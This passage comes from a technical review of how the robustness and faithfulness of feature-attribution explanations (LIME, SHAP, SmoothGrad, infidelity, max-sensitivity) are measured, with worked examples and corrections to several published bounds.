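$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\left[f(x_{S \cup i}) - f(x_S)\right].$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $x_S$ is $x$ with the features outside $S$ set to a reference value, such as zero. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so practical versions usually approximate the sum.

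In the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, feature 1 can be added to the empty subset or to the subset containing feature 2, each with weight ½. Adding it to the empty subset leaves the output at 0, while adding it to the other subset raises the output from 0 to $x_1 x_2$. Feature 1 therefore scores $x_1 x_2 / 2$, and by symmetry so does feature 2.

At (1, 1) the attribution is (0.5, 0.5), and at (1.1, 1.1) it is (0.605, 0.605). The attribution changes by 0.148 and the input by 0.141, so the ratio is 1.05.

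This is the largest ratio for any $x'$ whose features each differ from 1 by at most 0.1. Within a circle of radius 0.1, the maximum would be about 1.04. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the estimate with a ball but search a box, because a separate limit on each feature is easier to enforce. The difference is slight for two features, but for a 784-pixel image the corners of the box are 2.8 from the centre, compared with 0.1 for the surface of the ball.

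### The experiments

The comparison covered seven methods: LIME, SHAP, the simple gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. The value of $\epsilon$ was 0.1. Because LIME and SHAP were slow, the Bayesian optimisation used only 40 evaluations per input for them, instead of 200.

The first experiments applied LIME and SHAP to random forests, which average many decision trees, on standard datasets from the UCI repository. They left out the other methods, which needed access to gradients or activations. For one entry in the Boston housing data, the search found an almost identical entry with a considerably different explanation. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the model being explained was a logistic regression, and the experiment compared pairs among about 600 real test examples.

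Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested all seven methods on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a convolutional network as the classifier. Small perturbations significantly affected every method, LIME most of all. LIME scores whole patches of an image and keeps only a few of them, so a slight change can add a patch to the explanation or remove one. They conclude that methods that query the model on altered inputs are generally less stable than gradient methods.

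Gradient methods could also be unstable. For an ImageNet photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly indistinguishable image with a remarkably different gradient map, even though the probability a ResNet gave to that breed only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. This is an example rather than an average, because searching full-size photographs was too computationally demanding to do for more than a few images.

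### What the ratio depends on besides the explanation

Every estimate is a lower bound, and a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum. LIME and SHAP had the shorter searches and still had higher estimates, so the unequal search budgets are unlikely to explain their poor result, but they do make the size of the gap unreliable. Even 200 evaluations explore very little of a space with 784 dimensions.

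A more serious problem is that the ratio depends on the units of the input and of the attribution, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. Suppose a model's only feature is income, and a bank starts recording it in thousands of pounds instead of pounds. Distances between inputs shrink by a factor of 1,000. SHAP values stay the same, so SHAP's ratio rises by a factor of 1,000. The gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, so its ratio rises by a factor of a million. The change of units could therefore reverse which method looks more stable, although the model's decisions are the same.

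For the same reason, no value of the constant is ideal. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say so and use the estimate only to compare methods. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues later preferred values below 1 but not close to 0, arguing that a very low value means the explanation hardly changes with the input. That is a sensible reason to avoid zero, but the meaning of a value of 1 depends on the choice of units.

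Random sampling causes a different problem, because LIME draws new altered copies each time it runs, so two runs on the same input can disagree. If two runs typically differ by 0.01, the ratio is about 10 for inputs 0.001 apart and about 100 for inputs 0.0001 apart. The ratio grows without limit as the distance shrinks, even if the explanation would be stable with unlimited samples. A search for the highest ratio may therefore just find a point very close to $x$.

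*S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one test point from a breast cancer dataset and got differing results. *GLIME* (2023) traces the instability on images to LIME's default weighting, which slows the fit's convergence by giving most of the altered copies almost no weight. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each on each of 50 inputs from four datasets and checked how reliably each method ranked the features. SHAP was generally steadier than LIME, and on two of the datasets its scores for a random forest were practically identical in every run.

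*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed or choosing the samples deterministically. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report doing either. A fixed seed makes the ratio meaningful again, but the explanation still depends on the choice of seed.

Even without sampling noise, the model can produce very high ratios. A random forest's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its trees. If a jump changes the SHAP values by 0.1, an input 0.001 away from the threshold gets a ratio of about 100, and one 0.05 away gets about 2. The estimate for a random forest therefore depends partly on how close the test points happen to be to a threshold.

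### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the local Lipschitz estimate does not account for what happens inside the model. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points and perturbed one of the inputs. The network gave every perturbed point the same label as the original, but for some of them its internal activations resembled those for the other class. An explanation that reflects the model's reasoning should change for those points.

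They propose three measures, all of which require the predicted class to stay the same. Relative input stability (RIS) replaces both distances with proportional changes:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p,\; \epsilon_{min} \right)}.$$

Division inside the norms is feature by feature, and $\epsilon_{min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability (RRS) divides by the proportional change in a hidden layer's activations rather than in the input. Relative output stability (ROS), which Bhusal and colleagues used, divides by the change in the model's output scores. Higher values mean less stability for all three measures.

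Using proportional changes solves the problem with units, since recording income in thousands alters neither the numerator nor the denominator of RIS. But it gives great weight to features that hardly matter. If an attribution changes from (0.5, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.003), the second score has risen by 200%, so the numerator is 2. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses the same name for a version that divides the change by the norm of the whole attribution vector, which gives 0.004, a figure 500 times smaller.

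*T-Explainer* (2024) reports that the original code replaced large negative attributions with a fixed threshold, and so missed any instability in them.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets. They took 100 test points from each dataset and generated 50 neighbours per point by adding random noise. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on RRS and ROS, by 12.7% on average. Because they did not search for the worst neighbour, these scores are probably further below the true maximum than those from Bayesian optimisation.

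They also claim to prove that RIS is always below a constant multiple of RRS. Their proof relies on the assumption that the length of a change equals the length of the original vector times the length of the feature-by-feature proportional change, which is false in general. For example, if the second entry of (1, 0.01) doubles, the change has length 0.01, but the product is about 1. The claimed bound still held in all their experiments, where it averaged 233% above the measured value.

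Researchers still use RIS, sometimes as if it had an agreed scale. *DynSHAP* (2026), which adapts SHAP to predictions of survival over time, reports a log RIS of 3.49 on one medical dataset and describes its results as within the range the literature considers stable. If the logarithm is natural, the relative change in the attributions was about 33 times the relative change in the inputs. *T-Explainer* states that RIS and ROS have no ideal value, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola said of the original ratio.

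*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) averages the change in the explanation over Gaussian noise instead of taking the maximum. This average suits cooperative contexts better than adversarial ones.

### Explainer astuteness

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, ask how often nearby inputs get similar explanations. They define the astuteness of an explanation method as

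$$A_{r,\lambda} = \mathbb{P}\left( \|E(x) - E(x')\| \leq \lambda \|x - x'\| \;\middle|\; \|x - x'\| \leq r \right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are random draws from the data. If 90 of every 100 pairs within distance $r$ have a ratio of at most $\lambda$, astuteness is 0.9. One extreme pair hardly affects this score, whereas it would determine the local Lipschitz estimate.

Their main result connects astuteness to the smoothness of the model. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two nearby inputs. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without. Each output can change by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, because setting the same features to zero in both inputs cannot move them further apart. The weights add up to 1, so each SHAP value changes by at most $2L\|x - x'\|$. Combining $d$ features, with Euclidean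 distance, gives

$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \leq 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Khan and colleagues extend this to models that are smooth for most, but not all, pairs of inputs. The model must also be smooth on inputs with features set to zero, which may look nothing like real data.

The bound can be loose. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, the steepest slope for values between 0 and 1.1 is about 1.56, which gives a bound of 4.4, about four times the true maximum of 1.05.

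They trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. With a stronger limit, astuteness reached 1 at a lower $\lambda$ for SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, a method based on removing one feature at a time. They conclude that smoother models have more robust explanations, but scale also complicates this conclusion. Dividing a model's output by ten divides both $L$ and every SHAP value by ten, which can raise astuteness at a given $\lambda$ without changing the relative importance of any feature. The experiment does not separate this effect from a real gain in consistency.

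Khan and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP on four datasets. LIME had higher astuteness on all four for neural networks, while SHAP had higher astuteness on three for logistic regression. A method can therefore be more consistent between repeated runs, as Conti and colleagues found SHAP to be, without being more consistent between neighbouring inputs. The method with higher astuteness also had the better published RIS score in only five of the eight comparisons.

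The theory does not cover some methods. The standard version of LIME for tabular data can sort each feature into bins before it fits the linear model. Two inputs on either side of a bin boundary can then get completely different explanations however close they are, even if the model being explained is made smoother.

### A bound for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simplified version of LIME without the bins, which they call C-LIME. It draws altered copies from a Gaussian distribution around the input and fits an ordinary linear regression, with no weights and no penalty for complexity. They prove that, with unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation if they use the same Gaussian noise. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the score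 of feature $i$ is

$$E(x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I).$$

Both methods therefore score a feature by how closely the output varies with it under noise. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues state that if the model's gradient always has length at most $G$, the explanation is Lipschitz with constant $G/(2\sigma)$.

The printed constant is too small. Take $f(x) = |x|$, whose gradient has size 1 everywhere except at the kink. SmoothGrad's output at $x$ is $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its slope at zero is about $0.80/\sigma$. This exceeds the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$. The proof loses a factor of two when it converts between two measures of the difference between distributions, and correcting the slip gives

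$$\|E(x) - E(x')\|_2 \leq \frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|_2.$$

After the correction, models with larger gradients still allow less stable explanations, and wider noise still makes explanations more stable. Unlike the bound for SHAP, this bound does not grow with the number of features.

The guarantee applies to the average over infinitely many samples. A real run uses finitely many, and if each input gets fresh samples, the ratio can still grow without limit as the inputs get closer together. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues measured the remaining variation on simulated data, Polish company accounts and online shopping records. They compared each test input with 10 random neighbours and recorded the largest change in the explanation. This change approached zero for both SmoothGrad and C-LIME as the number of samples rose. SmoothGrad levelled off at around 200 samples, sooner than C-LIME and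 at a lower value.

Wider noise also makes the explanation less local. For $f(x) = |x|$ at $x = 1$, the true gradient is 1. SmoothGrad gives almost exactly 1 when $\sigma = 0.1$, but only 0.08 when $\sigma = 10$, because nearly half the samples fall on the other side of zero, where the slope is −1. The Lipschitz constant is 100 times smaller with the wider noise, but the explanation makes the feature look almost irrelevant.

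## Max-sensitivity, infidelity and the constant explanation

Very wide noise pushes SmoothGrad towards giving the same explanation for every input, which is perfectly robust but usually worthless. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by scoring explanations on both max-sensitivity, which measures robustness, and infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

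### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \leq r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|.$$

Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity does not divide by the distance between the inputs. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from a single input and the explanation is the gradient, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. At $x = -0.001$, the explanation changes by 1 over a distance of just over 0.001, so the Lipschitz ratio is about 1,000. At $x = -0.00001$, the ratio is about 100,000. With $r = 0.1$, max-sensitivity is 1 in both cases. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it is finite whenever the explanation's scores are bounded, whereas the ratio can be infinite for a ReLU network.

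The drawback is that max-sensitivity counts every instability within the radius equally. It is also 1 at $x = -0.09$, where the kink is 90 times further away, and drops to 0 at $x = -0.11$. The result therefore depends heavily on $r$. Like the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity has no side constraint.

Yeh and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.1 and took the largest change in the explanation among 50 random neighbours, which may not include the worst one. In the ReLU example, about half the random neighbours of −0.001 are positive, so 50 draws will almost certainly include one. Only 5% of the neighbours of −0.09 are positive, and 50 draws include none of them about 8% of the time. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes disturbed saliency maps much less than directed ones, so Yeh and colleagues' scores probably understate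 the worst case by a wide margin.

### Infidelity and the constant explanation

An explanation that gives every input the same scores has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value. It isn't always wrong: the gradient of the linear credit-score formula is both constant and correct. But a fixed list of scores picked at random would do equally well on max-sensitivity, so a second measure has to separate the two. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as

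$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\left(\delta^\top E(x) - \left[f(x) - f(x - \delta)\right]\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is a random change subtracted from the input, and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average over such changes. The sum of each feature's change times its score, $\delta^\top E(x)$, is the drop in output that the explanation predicts. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. The changes should be substantial, such as removing part of an image, whereas max-sensitivity uses changes that should not matter.

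For example, let $f(x) = x^2$, and let $\delta$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The gradient, $2x$, has an infidelity of 1 at every input. A constant explanation of 2 matches the gradient at $x = 1$, so it also has an infidelity of 1 there. At $x = 5$, the output falls by 9 when the input falls by 1 and rises by 11 when the input rises by 1, but the constant explanation predicts a fall of 2 and a rise of 2. The squared errors are 49 and 81, so its infidelity is 65. Because a constant explanation can have low infidelity at one input, infidelity only rules it out when researchers average over inputs where the model behaves differently.

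The distribution of $\delta$ can determine which explanation has lower infidelity. For $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) and the SHAP attribution is (0.5, 0.5). Setting one feature to zero lowers the output by 1, which the gradient predicts correctly, while SHAP predicts a drop of 0.5. Setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, but in this case SHAP is correct and the gradient predicts a drop of 2.

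Yeh and colleagues derive the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity. A form equivalent to theirs is

$$E^*(x) = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top\right]\right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(f(x) - f(x - \delta)\right)\right],$$

provided the inverse exists. These are the coefficients of a linear regression, without an intercept, that predicts changes in output from changes in input. Several existing methods turn out to be special cases. If $\delta$ is a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If $\delta$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation, once multiplied by the input, is occlusion. A particular weighting of feature subsets gives SHAP in the same way. When Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity with SHAP's own weighting, SHAP duly had the lowest score.

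They also propose two new explanations. Noisy Baseline replaces the input with a reference image plus Gaussian noise. Square removes square patches of an image, because removing a single pixel loses little information when its neighbours remain. Each has the lowest infidelity for its own perturbations by construction, so comparing it with other methods is informative only to the extent that those perturbations are reasonable.

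### Why smoothing can lower both measures

Smoothing replaces an explanation with its average over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient. The change in an average is never larger than the average of the changes, so the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at $x$ is at most the max-sensitivity of the original explanation averaged over inputs near $x$.

In the ReLU example, averaging the gradient over inputs within 0.2 cuts max-sensitivity at $x = -0.001$ from 1 to 0.25. But the bound applies to the average over the neighbourhood, and smoothing can increase max-sensitivity at individual inputs. At $x = -0.15$, the original gradient is 0 everywhere within the radius of 0.1, so max-sensitivity is 0. Smoothing raises it to 0.25 because the average includes positive inputs, where the gradient is 1.

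It is less obvious why smoothing should improve faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two inputs, $a$ and $b$. When $a$ is larger, the output rises only with $a$ if the gap between them, rounded down to a whole number, is even, and only with $b$ if it is odd. Moving from (20, 11.9) to (20, 12.1) raises the output from 16 to 16.1 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

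Raising $b$ by 4 increases the output by 2 from either starting point. The first gradient predicts no increase and the second predicts an increase of 4. Averaging the gradient over a very large region gives a result close to (0.5, 0.5), which predicts an increase of 2 both times. This smoothed explanation is almost constant, yet it is much more accurate than the gradient for changes of this size.

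The example also shows why instability can be a sign of unfaithfulness. The true effect of raising $b$ by 4 is the same at both inputs, so an explanation that predicts an effect of 0 at one and 4 at the other must be wrong for at least one. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation's predictions vary much more within a small region than the model's outputs do, its infidelity must be high somewhere near the input.

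A second theorem gives conditions under which smoothing lowers infidelity. With $E_k$ for the smoothed explanation and $k(x, z)$ for the weight that a nearby input $z$ gets in the average, the bound is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(E_k, x) \leq \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(E, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz.$$

$C_1$ is small when the model's response to $\delta$ varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the size of the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is small when those errors differ in sign between neighbours and cancel out in the average. Smoothing therefore helps most when the model is steady on a large scale and the explanation fluctuates around the right answer, as in the example above.

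The theorem's printed condition, $C_1 \leq 1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), is too weak. At that value $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$ is about −0.68, and the theorem would give a negative upper bound for an average of squares, which cannot be negative. The proof divides by this factor, so it works only when the factor is positive, which requires $C_1 < 1/4$, and it does hold under this stricter condition. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if $C_2$ is also less than $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1$ is 0.04, $C_2$ has to be below 0.6. Even then, the improvement is relative to the original explanation's average infidelity around $x$, which may differ from its infidelity at $x$.

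### Results on images

Yeh and colleagues compared the measures on 50 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They scaled explanations to length 1 before computing max-sensitivity, so its highest possible value is 2. To smooth an explanation, they averaged the explanations of 200 random neighbours of the image, with each pixel differing from the original by up to 0.2. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods they tested, is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network.

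| Dataset and explanation | Max-sensitivity, before → after smoothing | Infidelity, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
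| ImageNet, guided backpropagation × input | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

The MNIST results are the strongest. For two vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.86 corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees, and 0.23 to about 13 degrees. Infidelity for the gradient also fell by more than half.

Yeh and colleagues state that smoothing improved both measures for all base explanations on all datasets, but their reported results include two ties. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's max-sensitivity was 1.15 with and without smoothing, and on ImageNet the infidelity of guided backpropagation stayed at 0.15. Several other gains are slight. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity but had almost no effect on infidelity, so those results are mostly evidence that smoothing did not make infidelity worse.

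The two measures can also rank explanations in opposite orders. On ImageNet, Square had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, and the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Some of that sensitivity may be sampling noise, since the researchers estimated Square from 20,000 random perturbations of a high-dimensional image. On MNIST, Noisy Baseline's infidelity of 0.51 was by far the lowest among explanations not multiplied by the input, but its max-sensitivity of 0.35 was higher than the smoothed gradient's.

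Too much smoothing can increase infidelity. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0 in an appendix experiment, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

They also consider changing the model. If the Hessian's size never exceeds $L$ in the region that the perturbations cover, the gradient's max-sensitivity is at most $Lr$ and its infidelity is at most $L^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^4/2$. For $f(x) = x^2$ with steps of 1, $L$ is 2 and the second bound is 2, while the true infidelity is 1. A model with less curvature therefore has lower limits on both measures. The same appendix bounds the curvature of a softplus network by multiplying one factor per layer. This approach fails here, as it did for Ghorbani and colleagues. For example, two single-unit layers with weights of 1 give $f(x) = \log(2 + e^x)$, whose second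 derivative at zero is 2/9, more than three times the maximum of 1/16 that the product gives.

The researchers compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one, which scored lower on both measures for all eight explanations. These figures need caution because the ordinary network's gradient × input has a max-sensitivity of 2.32 here but 0.56 in the main results for the same dataset, and the score can't exceed 2 when explanations are scaled to length 1. Infidelity is also in squared units of the model's output, so a network with smaller outputs can score lower without having better explanations.

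### A test with people

Yeh and colleagues also checked whether low infidelity helps people understand a model. They made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained two classifiers, one that relied on the image and one on the caption. They showed 16 people an input, the model's prediction and a saliency map, and asked which half the model was using. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of two models and four explanations.

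People answered correctly 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, 53% with integrated gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad and 47% with the gradient. Guessing would give 50%. Each explanation received 32 answers, so these percentages correspond to about 28, 17, 16 and 15 correct answers. Infidelity ranked the four explanations in the same order. The first had a clear advantage, but the other three were each only about one answer apart, so their order means little.

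The winning explanation also had an advantage because its perturbations removed the left or right half of the picture. It therefore measured directly how much each half mattered, which was the question people had to answer. The result supports infidelity as a measure when the perturbations match the user's question. It does not test sensitivity. SmoothGrad is usually more robust than the gradient, but people did almost equally badly with both.

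Another check detects constant explanations without using infidelity. The researchers randomised the last layer of an ImageNet classifier and compared its saliency maps before and after. A constant explanation would not change. The average rank correlation between the two maps was 0.13 for Square, 0.17 for the gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, as many published saliency maps do, the correlations were 0.28, 0.57 and 0.62 respectively, so smoothing made the unsigned gradient slightly less responsive to the randomisation.

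### Does robustness cost faithfulness?

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the two measures need not trade off against each other, but Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that they can. They prove that the model's robustness determines the explanation's robustness, so a robust model's explanations are already robust. For a model that is not robust, averaging over neighbouring inputs gives strictly more robust explanations but can make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

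The claim about robust models depends on what "robust" means. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, notes that an explanation can change faster than the model itself. In the two-input example, the output never changes by more than the distance the input moves, but the gradient switches from one feature to the other. A model's robustness guarantees a robust gradient only if the model's slopes are stable as well as its outputs.

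The claim about SmoothGrad is compatible with the earlier results. Yeh and colleagues say the right amount of smoothing can improve faithfulness, and Tan and Tian say smoothing can reduce it. Measured by infidelity, smoothing did both in the MNIST experiment as the radius grew. Whether smoothing helps also depends on the size of the change the explanation has to predict. At (20, 11.9) in the two-input example, raising $b$ by 0.05 leaves the output at 16. The original gradient predicts this correctly, while the smoothed one predicts a rise of 0.025. For a rise of 4 in $b$, the smoothed gradient is the accurate one.

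Some studies define faithfulness in a way that largely determines their results. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) measures it by how close a SmoothGrad map stays to the simple gradient. The paper finds that stronger noise moves the map further away, which is almost unavoidable when the unsmoothed map is the standard. The robustness it studies is also of a different kind, namely whether networks trained on different data give similar maps for the same image. Smoothing made those maps more alike. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats a smoothed explanation as explaining a simpler substitute model, and calls its distance from the original model's explanation the "explanation gap". This formalises the objection that a NeurIPS reviewer raised to β-smoothing.

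*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) comes closer to a direct test. It introduces MeTFA, a technique for stabilising attributions, and scores the results on ordinary faithfulness metrics and on noise-resistant versions of them. MeTFA slightly lowered the ordinary scores for some methods but greatly raised the noise-resistant ones. A suggested reason is that the original explanations overfit artefacts at the exact input, which inflates their ordinary scores. This is plausible, but a metric that rewards resistance to noise will tend to favour a technique that removes noise.

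*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. Its example is a translation model that chooses a masculine Spanish word for "the doctor". A neuron triggers this choice, and in the model's training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so "doctor" and "male" are equally good labels for the neuron. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, but if it detects men, it may be harmless. Sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs would show which label is right.

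This is a good argument for testing explanations on new kinds of input, but it uses a broader sense of robustness than max-sensitivity, which covers only small changes around one input. Lee and colleagues also concede that both labels could be reproducible and that the only way to choose between them is to test their different predictions on new data, but they offer no such experiment of their own. The constant explanation shows that robustness alone cannot guarantee faithfulness, though the theorem about instability and infidelity supports the weaker claim that an explanation is unfaithful somewhere nearby if it changes much faster than the model.

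### Combining the two in one score

Researchers who want both properties can optimise explanations for a weighted sum of them. *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) does this with faithfulness, robustness and smoothness, so that users can set the balance between them.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, use a weighted sum to grade existing explanations. Their Trust Score is

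$$T = \alpha R + \beta F, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

with both weights set to 0.5 by default. The robustness score $R$ is 1 minus the average difference between the explanation of an input and the explanations of noisy copies. To compute the fidelity score $F$, they replace the $k$ most important features with their average values, giving a new input $x_{\setminus k}$. They then average

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

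over several values of $k$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features.

The formula for $F_k$ appears to be backwards. According to the text, a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction does not change. With a neural network and LIME, $F_3$ was 0.984, and Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that LIME's top three features are important. By the formula, replacing those features changed the prediction by only about 2%.

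This error brings back the problem of the constant explanation, which can get a perfect Trust Score even with the most misleading ranking possible. Suppose a model uses only one of the 83 features, and an explanation gives every input the same ranking, with that feature last. The explanation never changes, so $R$ is 1. The largest test replaces the other 82 features and leaves the important one alone, so $F$ is also 1.

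Adding the scores would still be a problem if the formula were corrected. A constant explanation always has $R = 1$, so with equal weights its Trust Score is at least 0.5 however unfaithful it is. The experiments include a similar case, in which SHAP gave every feature a score of zero for some inputs when explaining XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. To make the calculation possible, Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each score, which turns an all-zero explanation into one that treats all 83 features as equally important. XGBoost with SHAP then had the highest robustness of any combination, 0.978. Ralinirina and colleagues recognise that these explanations are uninformative, but the explanations still score highly on robustness.

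### Disagreement about faithfulness itself

Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness would prevent a method from making up for low faithfulness with high robustness, but researchers would still have to choose a faithfulness measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts can arise from the definitions of faithfulness alone.

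They compare infidelity with two measures for explanations that select a set of important features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected features remain, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed, and higher is better. Any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a model that rates reviews adds 0.6 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent", and 0.4 if it contains "recommend". A review with all three words scores 1. One explanation selects "superb" and another selects "recommend". Keeping only "superb" lowers the score by 0.4, and keeping only "recommend" lowers it by 0.6, so sufficiency favours "superb". Deleting "superb" changes nothing, because "excellent" is still there, while deleting "recommend" lowers the score by 0.4, so comprehensiveness favours "recommend".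 Both calculations are correct, but they differ because sufficiency measures how well a word supports the rating on its own, while comprehensiveness measures how much the rating depends on that word when the others are present.

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published criteria in terms of which altered inputs they compare, how they judge the model's response and how they combine the results. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves these choices open, and that they have to be justified by what the explanation is for. Their analysis does not cover robustness, but it helps explain why there is no general answer to whether robustness reduces faithfulness. Smoothing can make an explanation more or less faithful, depending on which altered inputs the criterion compares.

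Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. The relevant change to the input is then the whole gap between the two profiles. An explanation that was accurate only for tiny changes in income or debt would be of little use, and some smoothing might improve it. But if an engineer wants to know how a model responds to slight sensor noise, the same smoothing could hide that response.

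## Judging a set of important features by how easily the prediction can be changed

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure faithfulness on altered inputs that someone has to choose. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) instead takes the features that an explanation names as important and searches for the smallest change to them that changes the model's prediction. If the features matter, a small change should be enough. The attacks in earlier sections had to keep the prediction fixed, whereas this search tries to change it. The result measures whether the explanation picked the right features, not whether the explanation is stable.

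### The smallest label-changing perturbation

Suppose a model $f$ gives the input $x$ the label $y$. For a set of features $S$, the quantity to compute is

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y \;\text{ and }\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin S.$$

A good set has a low value for itself and a high value for its complement $\bar{S}$, which contains all the other features.

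Suppose a linear classifier with weights (3, 4, 0) outputs "yes" when its score is positive, and an input has a score of 5. Changing each feature in $S$ in proportion to its weight brings the score to zero over the shortest Euclidean distance, $5/\|w_S\|_2$.

| Set $S$ | Value for $S$ | Value for the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Feature 3 | no change works | 1.00 |
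| Features 1 and 2 | 1.00 | no change works |

Feature 2 does better than feature 1 on both values, as it should. Adding a feature to a set never makes either value worse, so the set of all features always gets the best possible result. Comparisons are therefore only meaningful between sets of the same size.

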